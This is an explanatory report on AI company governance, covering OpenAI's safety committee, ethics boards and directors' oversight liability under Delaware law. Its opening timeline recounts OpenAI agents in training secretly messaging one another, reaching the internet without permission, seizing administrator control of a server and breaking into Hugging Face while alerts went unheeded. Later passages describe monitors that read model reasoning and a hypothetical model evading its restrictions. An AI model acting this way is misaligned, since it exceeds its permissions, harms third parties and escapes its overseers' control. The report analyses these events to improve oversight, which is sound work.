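| 12 May | Agents in training begin leaving one another messages on an internal server | No sign that anyone noticed |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server | No sign that anyone noticed |
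| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to a security test and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' activity | Responders find the takeover and open a security incident; its leaders are unaware of the message board or its significance |
| 7 July | Security tests resume | The staff who run them |
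| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | Staff learn of it but do not connect it with OpenAI's agents |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data is affected | Staff still see no connection |
| 19 July | A new alert leads to an investigation | Security staff, who see no link with Hugging Face yet |
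| 20 July | Staff make the connection and tell Hugging Face | Security staff and, during the response, executives |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | Everyone |

People inside OpenAI saw warning signs in May, 46 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs had contributed to the incident, and that it should have responded sooner to some of those signs. It did not say whom the people who saw them had told, if anyone.

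The responders to the 27 June alert worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. When the same server collapsed on 5 July, the leaders handling the collapse either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. The warning got lost between people doing closely related jobs, before any executive could soften or withhold it. More diligent directors could not have caught that failure in a week, but at any meeting that spring they could have asked how many alerts about agents breaking their limits the company had closed without action.

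OpenAI has not said why the advice on 27 June was to let the test run. There may have been a good reason, because the test was meant to measure how well models attack computer systems, and activity that looked like an attack could have seemed a sign that it was working. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI's critics there found almost nothing in the report about what employees were thinking. This matters because a board trying to prevent a repetition needs to know whether staff misread the evidence, lacked the authority to stop the test or had got used to such incidents. According to Not For Private Gain, one employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that staff had got used to them.

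OpenAI's remedies deal mostly with the lower levels. Before the incident, the company had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have paged security staff more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied on 27 June, the test would probably have stopped. OpenAI is also writing a protocol on which behaviours to escalate, which teams must respond and who may halt or restart a test. The published outline sets no deadline for telling the SSC.

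### When the Safety and Security Committee knew

The earliest public sign that the committee knew came on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on new security controls and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI said it would go over the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group.

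None of these statements gives the date of the first briefing. In September, Not For Private Gain wrote that the public did not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures, and called on OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the committee informed.

The SSC seems most likely to have first heard of the problem on 20 or 21 July, because the leaders of the July response did not themselves understand what they were dealing with and could hardly have briefed a committee on it earlier. In that case, the body responsible for OpenAI's safety learned of the problem no earlier than the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. The next most likely date is 5 July, when staff opened the security incident. If the SSC heard then, it would have to explain whether it had agreed to restart the tests two days later.

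The press has also revealed things that OpenAI had not disclosed. Earlier in the year, another group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI may have told its directors without telling the public, but a director who read the story would have had good reason to check.

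### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research AI risks, to investigate its agents' behaviour. Three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's summary as reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that, apart from exceptions they identified, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is decent access for a company in an embarrassing crisis, and they produced a 91-page analysis from it.

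But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. That period covers the break-in and most of the agents' preparation for it, but excludes the warning signs a team saw in May, the advice on 27 June and the response to the server's collapse. The researchers could therefore tell the SSC much about why the agents misbehaved but very little about why the staff who noticed didn't stop them. OpenAI left the question about staff to its own continuing review of how it responds to such incidents. A committee that wanted an independent answer would have to commission its own review and set the dates it covers.

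### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and reassigned its subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed this report and added that no single team now had a full view of the risks. OpenAI had described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

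OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin's publication admitted that it should have asked for comment earlier. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

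Much of this dispute is over the word "disbanded". Both sides agree that separate leaders handle separate risks, and a biologist's work can improve when it is done near other biologists. The change does affect what directors hear, because risks can combine. If one specialist assesses an agent's hacking and another assesses its ability to coordinate with other agents, they may underestimate how dangerous the two abilities are together. If only Jain brings the leaders' work together, she becomes the only person who can describe the combined risks to the board, so the SSC should at least hear from each leader directly now and then.

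### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. A week later, the three published a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. They said they were writing because these bodies were responsible for overseeing safety and the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

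Each of the three gave a different account of the reason. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that he was told verbally, but never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) explains that she had the access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

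Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing any documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The three also deny leaking information to the press about a new OpenAI model, and say nobody asked them about a rumour that a "board-level memo" had been shared.

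OpenAI defended the dismissals but gave few details. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported the company's statement that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

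Outsiders can't settle this, because employers often keep the details of a dismissal private, sometimes for the employee's sake. People with good motives do break confidentiality rules. Wang acknowledges opening a message she should not have seen, and Balesni acknowledges sharing edited material outside the company. Korbak's case is the most troubling for anyone relying on outside evaluators. If his account is right, the employee who dealt most closely with the investigators lost his job over how he dealt with them, and his successor will be tempted to tell the next investigators as little as possible. OpenAI may have had a better reason than the one he remembers hearing, but its staff don't know what it was and will draw their own conclusions.

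The three former employees asked OpenAI to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, as it had promised in September, and to avoid developments that would make its most advanced models harder to monitor. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That last request is sensible and easy to meet, whoever is right about the dismissals. The SSC can look into the rest of the dispute itself by asking for the investigation file, questioning the head of safety, and speaking to METR and the three former employees without a manager in the room.

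## Safety committees and ethics boards

A company can assign scrutiny of its AI projects to a committee of its own directors or to an outside ethics board. Delaware law lets a board of directors delegate most of its powers to such a committee, whose decisions then count as the board's own. If the committee refuses to approve a release, managers who launch the model anyway are defying the board. An ethics board usually consists of academics, lawyers and campaigners who have none of the directors' legal authority. They can normally only advise, unless the company has agreed by contract to follow their decisions.

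The names of these bodies do not reliably indicate who sits on them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, and Meta's Oversight Board includes no Meta directors.

### Five choices in designing an ethics board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is a detailed guide to setting up an ethics board. It covers the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision rules and resources. It focuses more on accidents and misuse that could hurt large numbers of people than on lawsuits or bad publicity for the company. Most of its advice also applies to committees of directors.

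An ethics board has the most direct influence if it reviews models before release, when the company can still fix or withhold them. It could also help teams assess risks, but those teams may then check their own work less carefully. Reviewing the company's risk management adds little if internal auditors already do it, and interpreting the company's ethical principles matters only if staff take them seriously. Schuett and colleagues see promise in making the board a contact point for whistleblowers, if employees know about it and trust it. Employees may also contact a board too late for it to help them. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) after the company had dismissed them, when the committee could no longer protect their jobs.

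The choice of legal structure trades information against independence. Employees on an internal board hear things from colleagues and understand how the company works, but managers can disband the board, and members who oppose a profitable project may damage their careers. Internal boards can still have influence, as when a review committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its model for predicting the shapes of proteins. An external board can be a separate legal entity with a contract that binds the company. Its members have less to fear from managers, but they know mainly what the company chooses to tell them. The paper predicts that few companies will accept an external board with binding powers, because they would lose some of their own.

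Whoever picks the first members strongly influences whether the board survives. The board is more independent if it fills later vacancies itself and the company cannot remove members because of what they decide. Most of the boards in the paper had 10 to 20 members. A larger board can handle more cases and is less affected by one member's conflict of interest, but a smaller one reaches agreement more easily. Members who spend an hour or two a week on the work can comment on principles but will struggle to judge complicated test results.

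Voting rules can decide the outcome of a board's vote. Suppose a board has ten members and seven attend a meeting. A majority of those present is four votes, but a majority of all members is six, so under the second rule two dissenters can block a decision. Schuett and colleagues warn that demanding rules can bias a board towards inaction. The default is at least as important as the voting rule because it determines the effect of inaction. A deadlock stops a model's release if the company needs the board's approval, but allows it if the board has to vote to object.

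A company can ignore even a binding decision by an external board. It may have reserved the right to override the board, and if not, it faces a claim for breach of contract. Board members without a contract can still publish their objections or resign, and employees may threaten to leave in support.

Funding also affects a board's independence, because a company that funds it year by year can threaten to stop. Committing the money several years ahead weakens that threat. Access to information is harder to secure, since managers can delay it or bury the important part in a long document. One recommendation is to compare several sources, because managers' reports may be too favourable and whistleblowers' reports too negative.

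### Google, Axon and Meta

Three companies' experiences show how much these choices matter. The figures in the table come from Schuett and colleagues and describe the boards as of 2023 or earlier.

| Body | Members | Meetings of the whole body | Force of its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | 8 | Four a year planned | Advice |
| Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board | 11 | Two a year, with contact in between | Advice |
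| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | One a year, plus emergencies | Binding on individual content decisions |

Google announced its council in March 2019 and closed it about a week later. Two of the eight members were controversial, above all Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose views on transgender people led employees to petition for her removal. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest on Twitter. The paper's lesson is that companies should often let a special committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members. That would probably have avoided this dispute, but the council was also easier to abolish than to defend because it had no contract, no legal powers and no past work that anyone would miss.

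Members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, received $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, supplied staff support and research. In 2019 Axon followed the board's advice not to put face recognition in its body cameras. The board later advised against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. In June 2022, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced plans for such drones in schools without consulting the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

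The resignations probably helped stop Axon's drones after advice had failed, but the members who left could not apply that pressure again, and they lost their say over the company's other products. Later that year, Axon set up a new council to comment on a limited number of products in terms of ethics and racial equity.

Meta gave its Oversight Board much firmer protection. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the board's members. Members work part-time for a reported six-figure salary and serve three-year terms, renewable twice. The board's annual budget is about $20 million. Meta can't simply cut that budget after a ruling it dislikes, but the board is not wholly independent because Meta appoints the trustees.

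Meta's Oversight Board can override the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. In 2021, for example, the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company had set no end date, and Facebook then limited the suspension to two years. The board's policy recommendations are only advisory, and its binding powers do not cover the release of AI models. AI companies have been slower to give outsiders a binding vote on releases, probably because delaying a model for a month could cost a developer many millions of dollars in sales, while restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing.

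### What lets a body change a decision

For an oversight body, a formal say before the decision seems to matter more than prestige. Its position is strongest if the company cannot go ahead until the body has answered. Axon's advisers influenced the decision on face recognition because the company consulted them while it was still deciding, but it did not consult them about drones in schools. The members who resigned said they had pleaded with Axon to pull back before the announcement, but they had no power to delay it.

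For an ethics board to have influence, the company must lose something by ignoring it. Meta would break a public commitment if it refused to carry out its Oversight Board's ruling, and Axon faced the embarrassment of nine resignations from its ethics board. Google could drop its council before it had given any advice. All three groups included people from outside the company, so independence from management cannot by itself explain why some had more influence.

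Members of a safety committee or ethics board need enough information and time to recognise a bad decision. Meta's Oversight Board has an easier task than a body reviewing AI models, because its members can usually read the disputed post themselves. Someone deciding whether an AI agent is safe needs test results, access to the people who ran the tests and some idea of what they failed to test.

A board committee can have both the right to review a decision before it is made and the authority to block it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has both powers on paper, though it began with much weaker ones.

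### How the SSC became independent of management

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, when the company had just begun training its next leading model. Bret Taylor chaired the committee, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards.

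This group knew the company's systems well but could not act as a check on management. Altman would have judged safeguards he was responsible for as chief executive, alongside employees who reported to him, and then voted on the recommendations as a director. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August. OpenAI highlighted his research on making AI models robust. His appointment gave the committee a director with relevant technical expertise who did not work for the company.

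In September 2024, after the 90-day review, the board turned the SSC from an advisory committee into an independent oversight committee with Kolter as chair, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman left the committee. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described it as having authority to delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved.

### The SSC's powers since October 2025

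When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) placed the SSC in the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation rather than in the new for-profit company, OpenAI Group. A committee of one corporation's board has no automatic authority over another corporation, so the memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If managers ignored a refusal, the Foundation could sue to enforce the contract or, more quickly, replace OpenAI Group's directors.

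The chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of OpenAI Group. The chair may still attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and receives the information that board regularly gets, plus anything else the board is sent about safety and security. These rights are generous, but they mostly cover information that managers have already chosen to give the directors.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. For example, a model might score just below the level of hacking ability at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. The committee could still hold it back because the testers had too little time, or because the model behaved oddly in ways the tests did not measure. Without this power, whoever wrote the thresholds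 would largely determine what the committee could do.

The SSC's power to require safeguards or stop a release is especially important when the thresholds are out of date. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had designated its forthcoming model Astra as having critical cyber capabilities, although the framework did not yet set out safeguards for that level. The framework dated from April 2025, so it also omitted the SSC's power. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework. Until it did, the committee had to judge safeguards that staff were devising ad hoc.

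In these decisions, the SSC's members may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh investors' financial interests. The same rule applies to OpenAI Group's directors on safety and security matters, so neither the committee nor the directors can properly justify a risky launch by saying that investors need the revenue. The Foundation must also notify the California Attorney General before making any material change to the SSC's authority, which makes it harder to weaken the committee quietly.

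The committee's power to intervene before a release is less clear. The memorandum says the committee oversees safety practices in both the development and deployment of models, but it mentions only the power to halt a release. That power would not have helped when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. The approval right might well cover such tests, depending on which actions count as "relating to safety and security" under the contract.

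### Two delays, and what OpenAI has not disclosed

The best public evidence of how the committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Lopatto and Field reported the same number in their trial coverage for The Verge. The committee's requests for more data had caused other delays. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

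This is evidence that the committee can change a decision, though Kolter was describing his own committee's work. The informal delays may reveal more about its influence, because a chair who can hold up a launch by asking for another table of results rarely needs to use a formal power. It is less clear why managers did not resist. They may have respected the committee's judgement, or it may have asked only for delays that they could easily accept. A formal delay could be anything from a two-day wait for one more test to a three-month wait for a new safeguard.

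Outsiders can't tell which it was because the public record doesn't show when the delays happened or why the committee wanted them. The testimony also came two months before the Hugging Face incident, so it can't show how the SSC handled its hardest test so far.

A later delay shows how hard it is to identify the committee's influence from outside. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns among the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because its greater persistence in completing tasks had to be balanced against unauthorised behaviour. The SSC may have asked for the delay, approved it or only heard about it. If staff stopped the model before the committee had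 to, that would reflect well on them but would not be evidence of the committee's power.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the September 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's authority and the contract wording that gives the committee its approval right. The group also wants to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon and whether it would keep its rights after a stock market listing. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give the contract containing the approval right to the California Attorney General, so at least one outside official should be able to read it. Publishing the wording would be easy and reveal nothing that helps an attacker or a competitor. OpenAI has a better case for keeping some details of individual reviews private, since they may describe weaknesses in its models.

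### Paul Christiano's appointment and the shortage of staff

Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 gave the SSC a second specialist in AI safety. He previously worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI act in line with human interests. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, joining Kolter, who had been the only committee member in that role.

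Christiano (2026) explained his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research, improve very rapidly and escape human control. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He did not think that OpenAI or the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believed that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He hoped to contribute expertise to the committee and said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

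*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment looked like a public relations move. It came during an uproar over safety and about six weeks before the deadline for naming a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. The timing supports some suspicion, but a company looking only for good publicity would be unlikely to choose someone who publicly gives those odds. His reputation also gives him some of the leverage Axon's advisers had, because his resignation in protest would badly embarrass OpenAI. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, a standard that the SSC's own work has largely failed to meet so far.

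His arrival does little to relieve the committee's shortage of time. Kolter runs a university department and Christiano advises the US government. Kolter testified, as reported by Lopatto and Field, that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. A few part-time directors cannot follow all of that work or reliably notice what the specialists have missed. The Foundation still has no known staff to help them, although Not For Private Gain noted that it had hired people to make grants and run its operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which partly excuses the description, but it leaves out the power of the nonprofit's committee to stop a release.

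*OpenAI Report Card* overstates the memorandum when it claims that the Foundation must staff the SSC properly. The memorandum does not mention staff for the committee, but it does require OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides.

The Foundation therefore has a strong basis for demanding help, and if the committee still has no staff of its own, the Foundation's directors share the blame with the company. Employees on loan from OpenAI Group would know its systems but would depend on its executives for their careers. The Foundation would do better to hire a few evaluators itself and have them report to Kolter, so that someone outside management could follow up a worrying alert between committee meetings.

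## Directors' legal liability for failing to oversee risk

If a board ignores a serious risk that then harms the company, shareholders can sue to make the directors personally compensate the company. Delaware's courts developed most of the law on such claims. That law applies unchanged to OpenAI Group and Anthropic, even though both are public benefit corporations. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state and SpaceX in Texas, where judges may look to Delaware's rulings but need not follow them.

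Lawyers call this Caremark liability, after a 1996 case. The judge described it as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes that this is still true.

### How the courts built the test

Caremark International, a health-care company, paid about $250 million after employees gave doctors illegal payments for referring patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Under the older view, directors could trust employees until something made them suspicious. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must also try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about lawbreaking.

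The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this idea in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) explains that, under the ruling, directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. Lawyers usually base the second kind of claim on ignored "red flags". The bank's directors won because they had a reasonable system, even though it had failed.

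*Stone v. Ritter* also made good faith part of the duty of loyalty. Most companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware doesn't allow a charter to excuse disloyalty or bad faith. A shareholder must therefore show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, not just that they were grossly negligent.

For years, courts dismissed almost every claim that directors had failed to oversee risk at an early stage of the case. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case over a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and the minutes did not record managers telling the directors about bad test results. The company replied that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme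 Court held that regulatory compliance was management's work, and that the board itself had to make an effort to monitor a risk so central to the business, which the court called "mission critical".

That ruling only allowed the case to continue. The trial took place in early 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) reported that the directors' testimony had given the court some doubt about the company's reporting system, but still called a result in the directors' favour highly probable.

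Boeing's shareholders sued after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations and legal problem. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claims against the directors go ahead, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. The defendant was the company's former head of human resources. At an AI developer, the same reasoning would apply to a head of safety who deliberately kept an alarming test result from the chief executive and the board. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* links the McDonald's ruling to *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which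 a user's parents sued officers as well as the company. The connection is loose because officers owe this duty to the company, so the parents cannot enforce it and have to rely on other law, such as the law on defective products.

### Getting the records and bringing the suit

An oversight claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. Directors are unlikely to sue themselves, so the law lets a shareholder bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Any money recovered goes to the company.

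The shareholder must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile, which usually means showing that at least half of the current directors are too compromised to decide. A director may be compromised, for example, by facing a substantial likelihood of liability or by depending on someone who does. The suit is therefore much harder to bring if the company has replaced most of its directors since the events. In 2024, a judge dismissed a suit alleging that T-Mobile had failed to stop its parent company from centralising customer data to train AI. According to Law360 (2024), the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue would be futile.

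Shareholders have to plead all this in detail before they can question witnesses or demand evidence in the ordinary way. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law helps by letting shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Shareholders used it against Facebook, now Meta, in 2018. The company resisted, lost a trial over the records alone, and then handed over 33,888 pages, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

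Delaware's legislature narrowed this right in March 2025. A shareholder can now normally get only formal records, such as board minutes, annual accounts, directors' independence questionnaires and the papers directors received in connection with an action they took. A company can therefore argue that it may withhold the papers for a safety briefing that ended without a vote. To get other records, such as emails, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential. The same legislation made deals with controlling shareholders easier to defend and the independence of a listed company's directors harder to challenge, but it did not change the oversight test.

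The narrower list of records still covers most of what directors formally saw, which is usually the central question in an oversight case. It leaves out warnings that reached them informally, such as Sutskever's memo about Altman or the hallway conversation about GPT-4's skipped safety review, and a shareholder relying on minutes would probably not have learned of either.

### A board that never discusses model safety

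Suppose an AI developer's nine directors meet eight times a year for two years. They discuss revenue, chips and hiring, but never whether the company's models are safe. No committee is responsible for safety, and managers haven't been told to report dangerous test results to the board. One of the company's agents then shuts down a hospital's computers, and the company pays $300 million to settle the resulting claims.

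The 2025 restrictions would do little to hinder a shareholder in this case. The minutes would be enough, because the main evidence would be that they do not mention safety, as it was at Blue Bell. If the company had kept no minutes, a court could order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

Directors of a company that sells AI agents to hospitals would have a weak argument that model safety is not central to its business in the way that food safety is to an ice cream maker's. The argument would be weaker still if the company's own published policies warned of catastrophe. Bafus and colleagues think AI oversight may well follow cybersecurity, which the Court of Chancery has recognised as an increasingly important subject for boards. But the question is still open. *Operational AI Washing*, a June 2026 Law360 article by lawyers, reported that no final Delaware decision had yet applied the doctrine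 to failures of AI governance.

The suit would probably survive a motion to dismiss, and then it would probably settle. If it went to judgment, the shareholder would still have to prove bad faith, and directors who sincerely believed that the safety team was managing the risks might win.

The leading developers have mostly protected themselves against claims that their directors failed to oversee risk. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for instance, exists to protect the public, but its regular meetings also give OpenAI's directors evidence that they had a system for overseeing safety.

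### A board that hears the warning and proceeds

At a second developer, the head of safety tells the directors that a new model evaded its restrictions in three of a thousand tests. The directors question her, pay an outside laboratory to repeat the tests and require extra monitoring. They then approve the release by six votes to three, and the minutes record each side's reasons. After the release, the same hospital accident happens.

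This board knew far more about the danger than the first one did, yet it is much harder to sue. Its minutes prove that the directors were warned, but also that they took the warning seriously. A judge would ask whether they acted in good faith, and the business judgment rule would protect their decision even if most engineers thought it foolish.

Boeing's second oversight case shows how far that protection extends. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts after a repair. Eight people suffered minor injuries. A government audit then found 97 alleged breaches of manufacturing rules. Shareholders obtained the board's records and devoted 95 pages of their complaint to warnings the directors had received over three years.

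Zurn, by now a justice of the state's Supreme Court but sitting in the lower court for this case, dismissed it on 13 August 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) explains that the judge worried the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. "If everything is a red flag, then nothing is," Zurn wrote. Since the crashes, Boeing had set up a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, and the board discussed safety at every meeting. It had also agreed to slow production for the sake of quality.

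The result is defensible but uncomfortable. Yim, Cohen and Weiden point out in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the board had received reports of the same record-keeping failures for years without meaningful improvement. The directors still avoided liability because they had paid attention to the problem. A judge who took the same approach to an AI developer would ask whether the directors were following the alerts about misbehaving agents, but might not ask whether the number of alerts had fallen.

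*Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, stresses the value of written records of how a board investigated and followed up. Their firm represented the Boeing defendants. The advice is good, and a board that has to write down its reasons may well think harder about them, but a cynical board could keep such records without changing any of its decisions.

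A careful record doesn't protect directors if it shows them choosing to break the law. Regions Bank charged customers illegal overdraft fees, and its board took about a year and a half to stop the practice while the bank worked out how to replace the revenue. In 2025 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let a suit against the directors continue. It seeks to recover from them personally the $191 million that the bank paid under its settlement with a federal regulator, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Caremark Claim Survives Board’s Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*. Like Boeing's directors, the Regions directors had considered the problem, but they appeared to have decided to let the illegal practice continue for a while.

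### Harmful conduct within the law

Delaware courts let directors take large risks with the company's money and reputation, but give them no discretion to disobey a clear legal duty. When shareholders sued Citigroup's directors for missing the danger of subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims in 2009 because misjudging the housing market is not illegal. Judges sometimes speak of directors ignoring a looming corporate disaster of any kind, so an oversight claim does not strictly require lawbreaking, but claims without it are very hard to win in practice.

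Much of what troubles people about AI companies is lawful, or at least not clearly unlawful. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for planning gun violence. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, a safety team urged the company to tell the authorities, but its leaders deactivated the account without doing so because the case did not meet an internal threshold of "credible and imminent" danger. In February 2026 the account's owner carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Victims' lawyers have since filed seven suits.

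If directors had known about that account and agreed with the decision, many people would think they had acted wrongly. An oversight claim against them would still be weak unless a law required the company to report the user, because they would have made a judgement about a risk, however badly it turned out. Canada has since introduced legislation that could make such reports compulsory. If it does, a board that accepted the same inaction would face a much stronger claim.

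Juries can also change what counts as a legal risk. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenage user, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that after such a verdict a board must monitor consumer safety, because it can no longer dismiss a dangerous product feature as ordinary business risk. That seems right about monitoring, but a board that studied the verdict, changed a few settings and kept the profitable feature would have much the same defence as Boeing's board.

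### Safety rules that now bind AI developers

Legislators can close part of this gap by turning an ethical question into a legal duty. California, New York and the European Union have done this for the most advanced AI models, though none of their rules makes directors personally liable to the public.

| Rules | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
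| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
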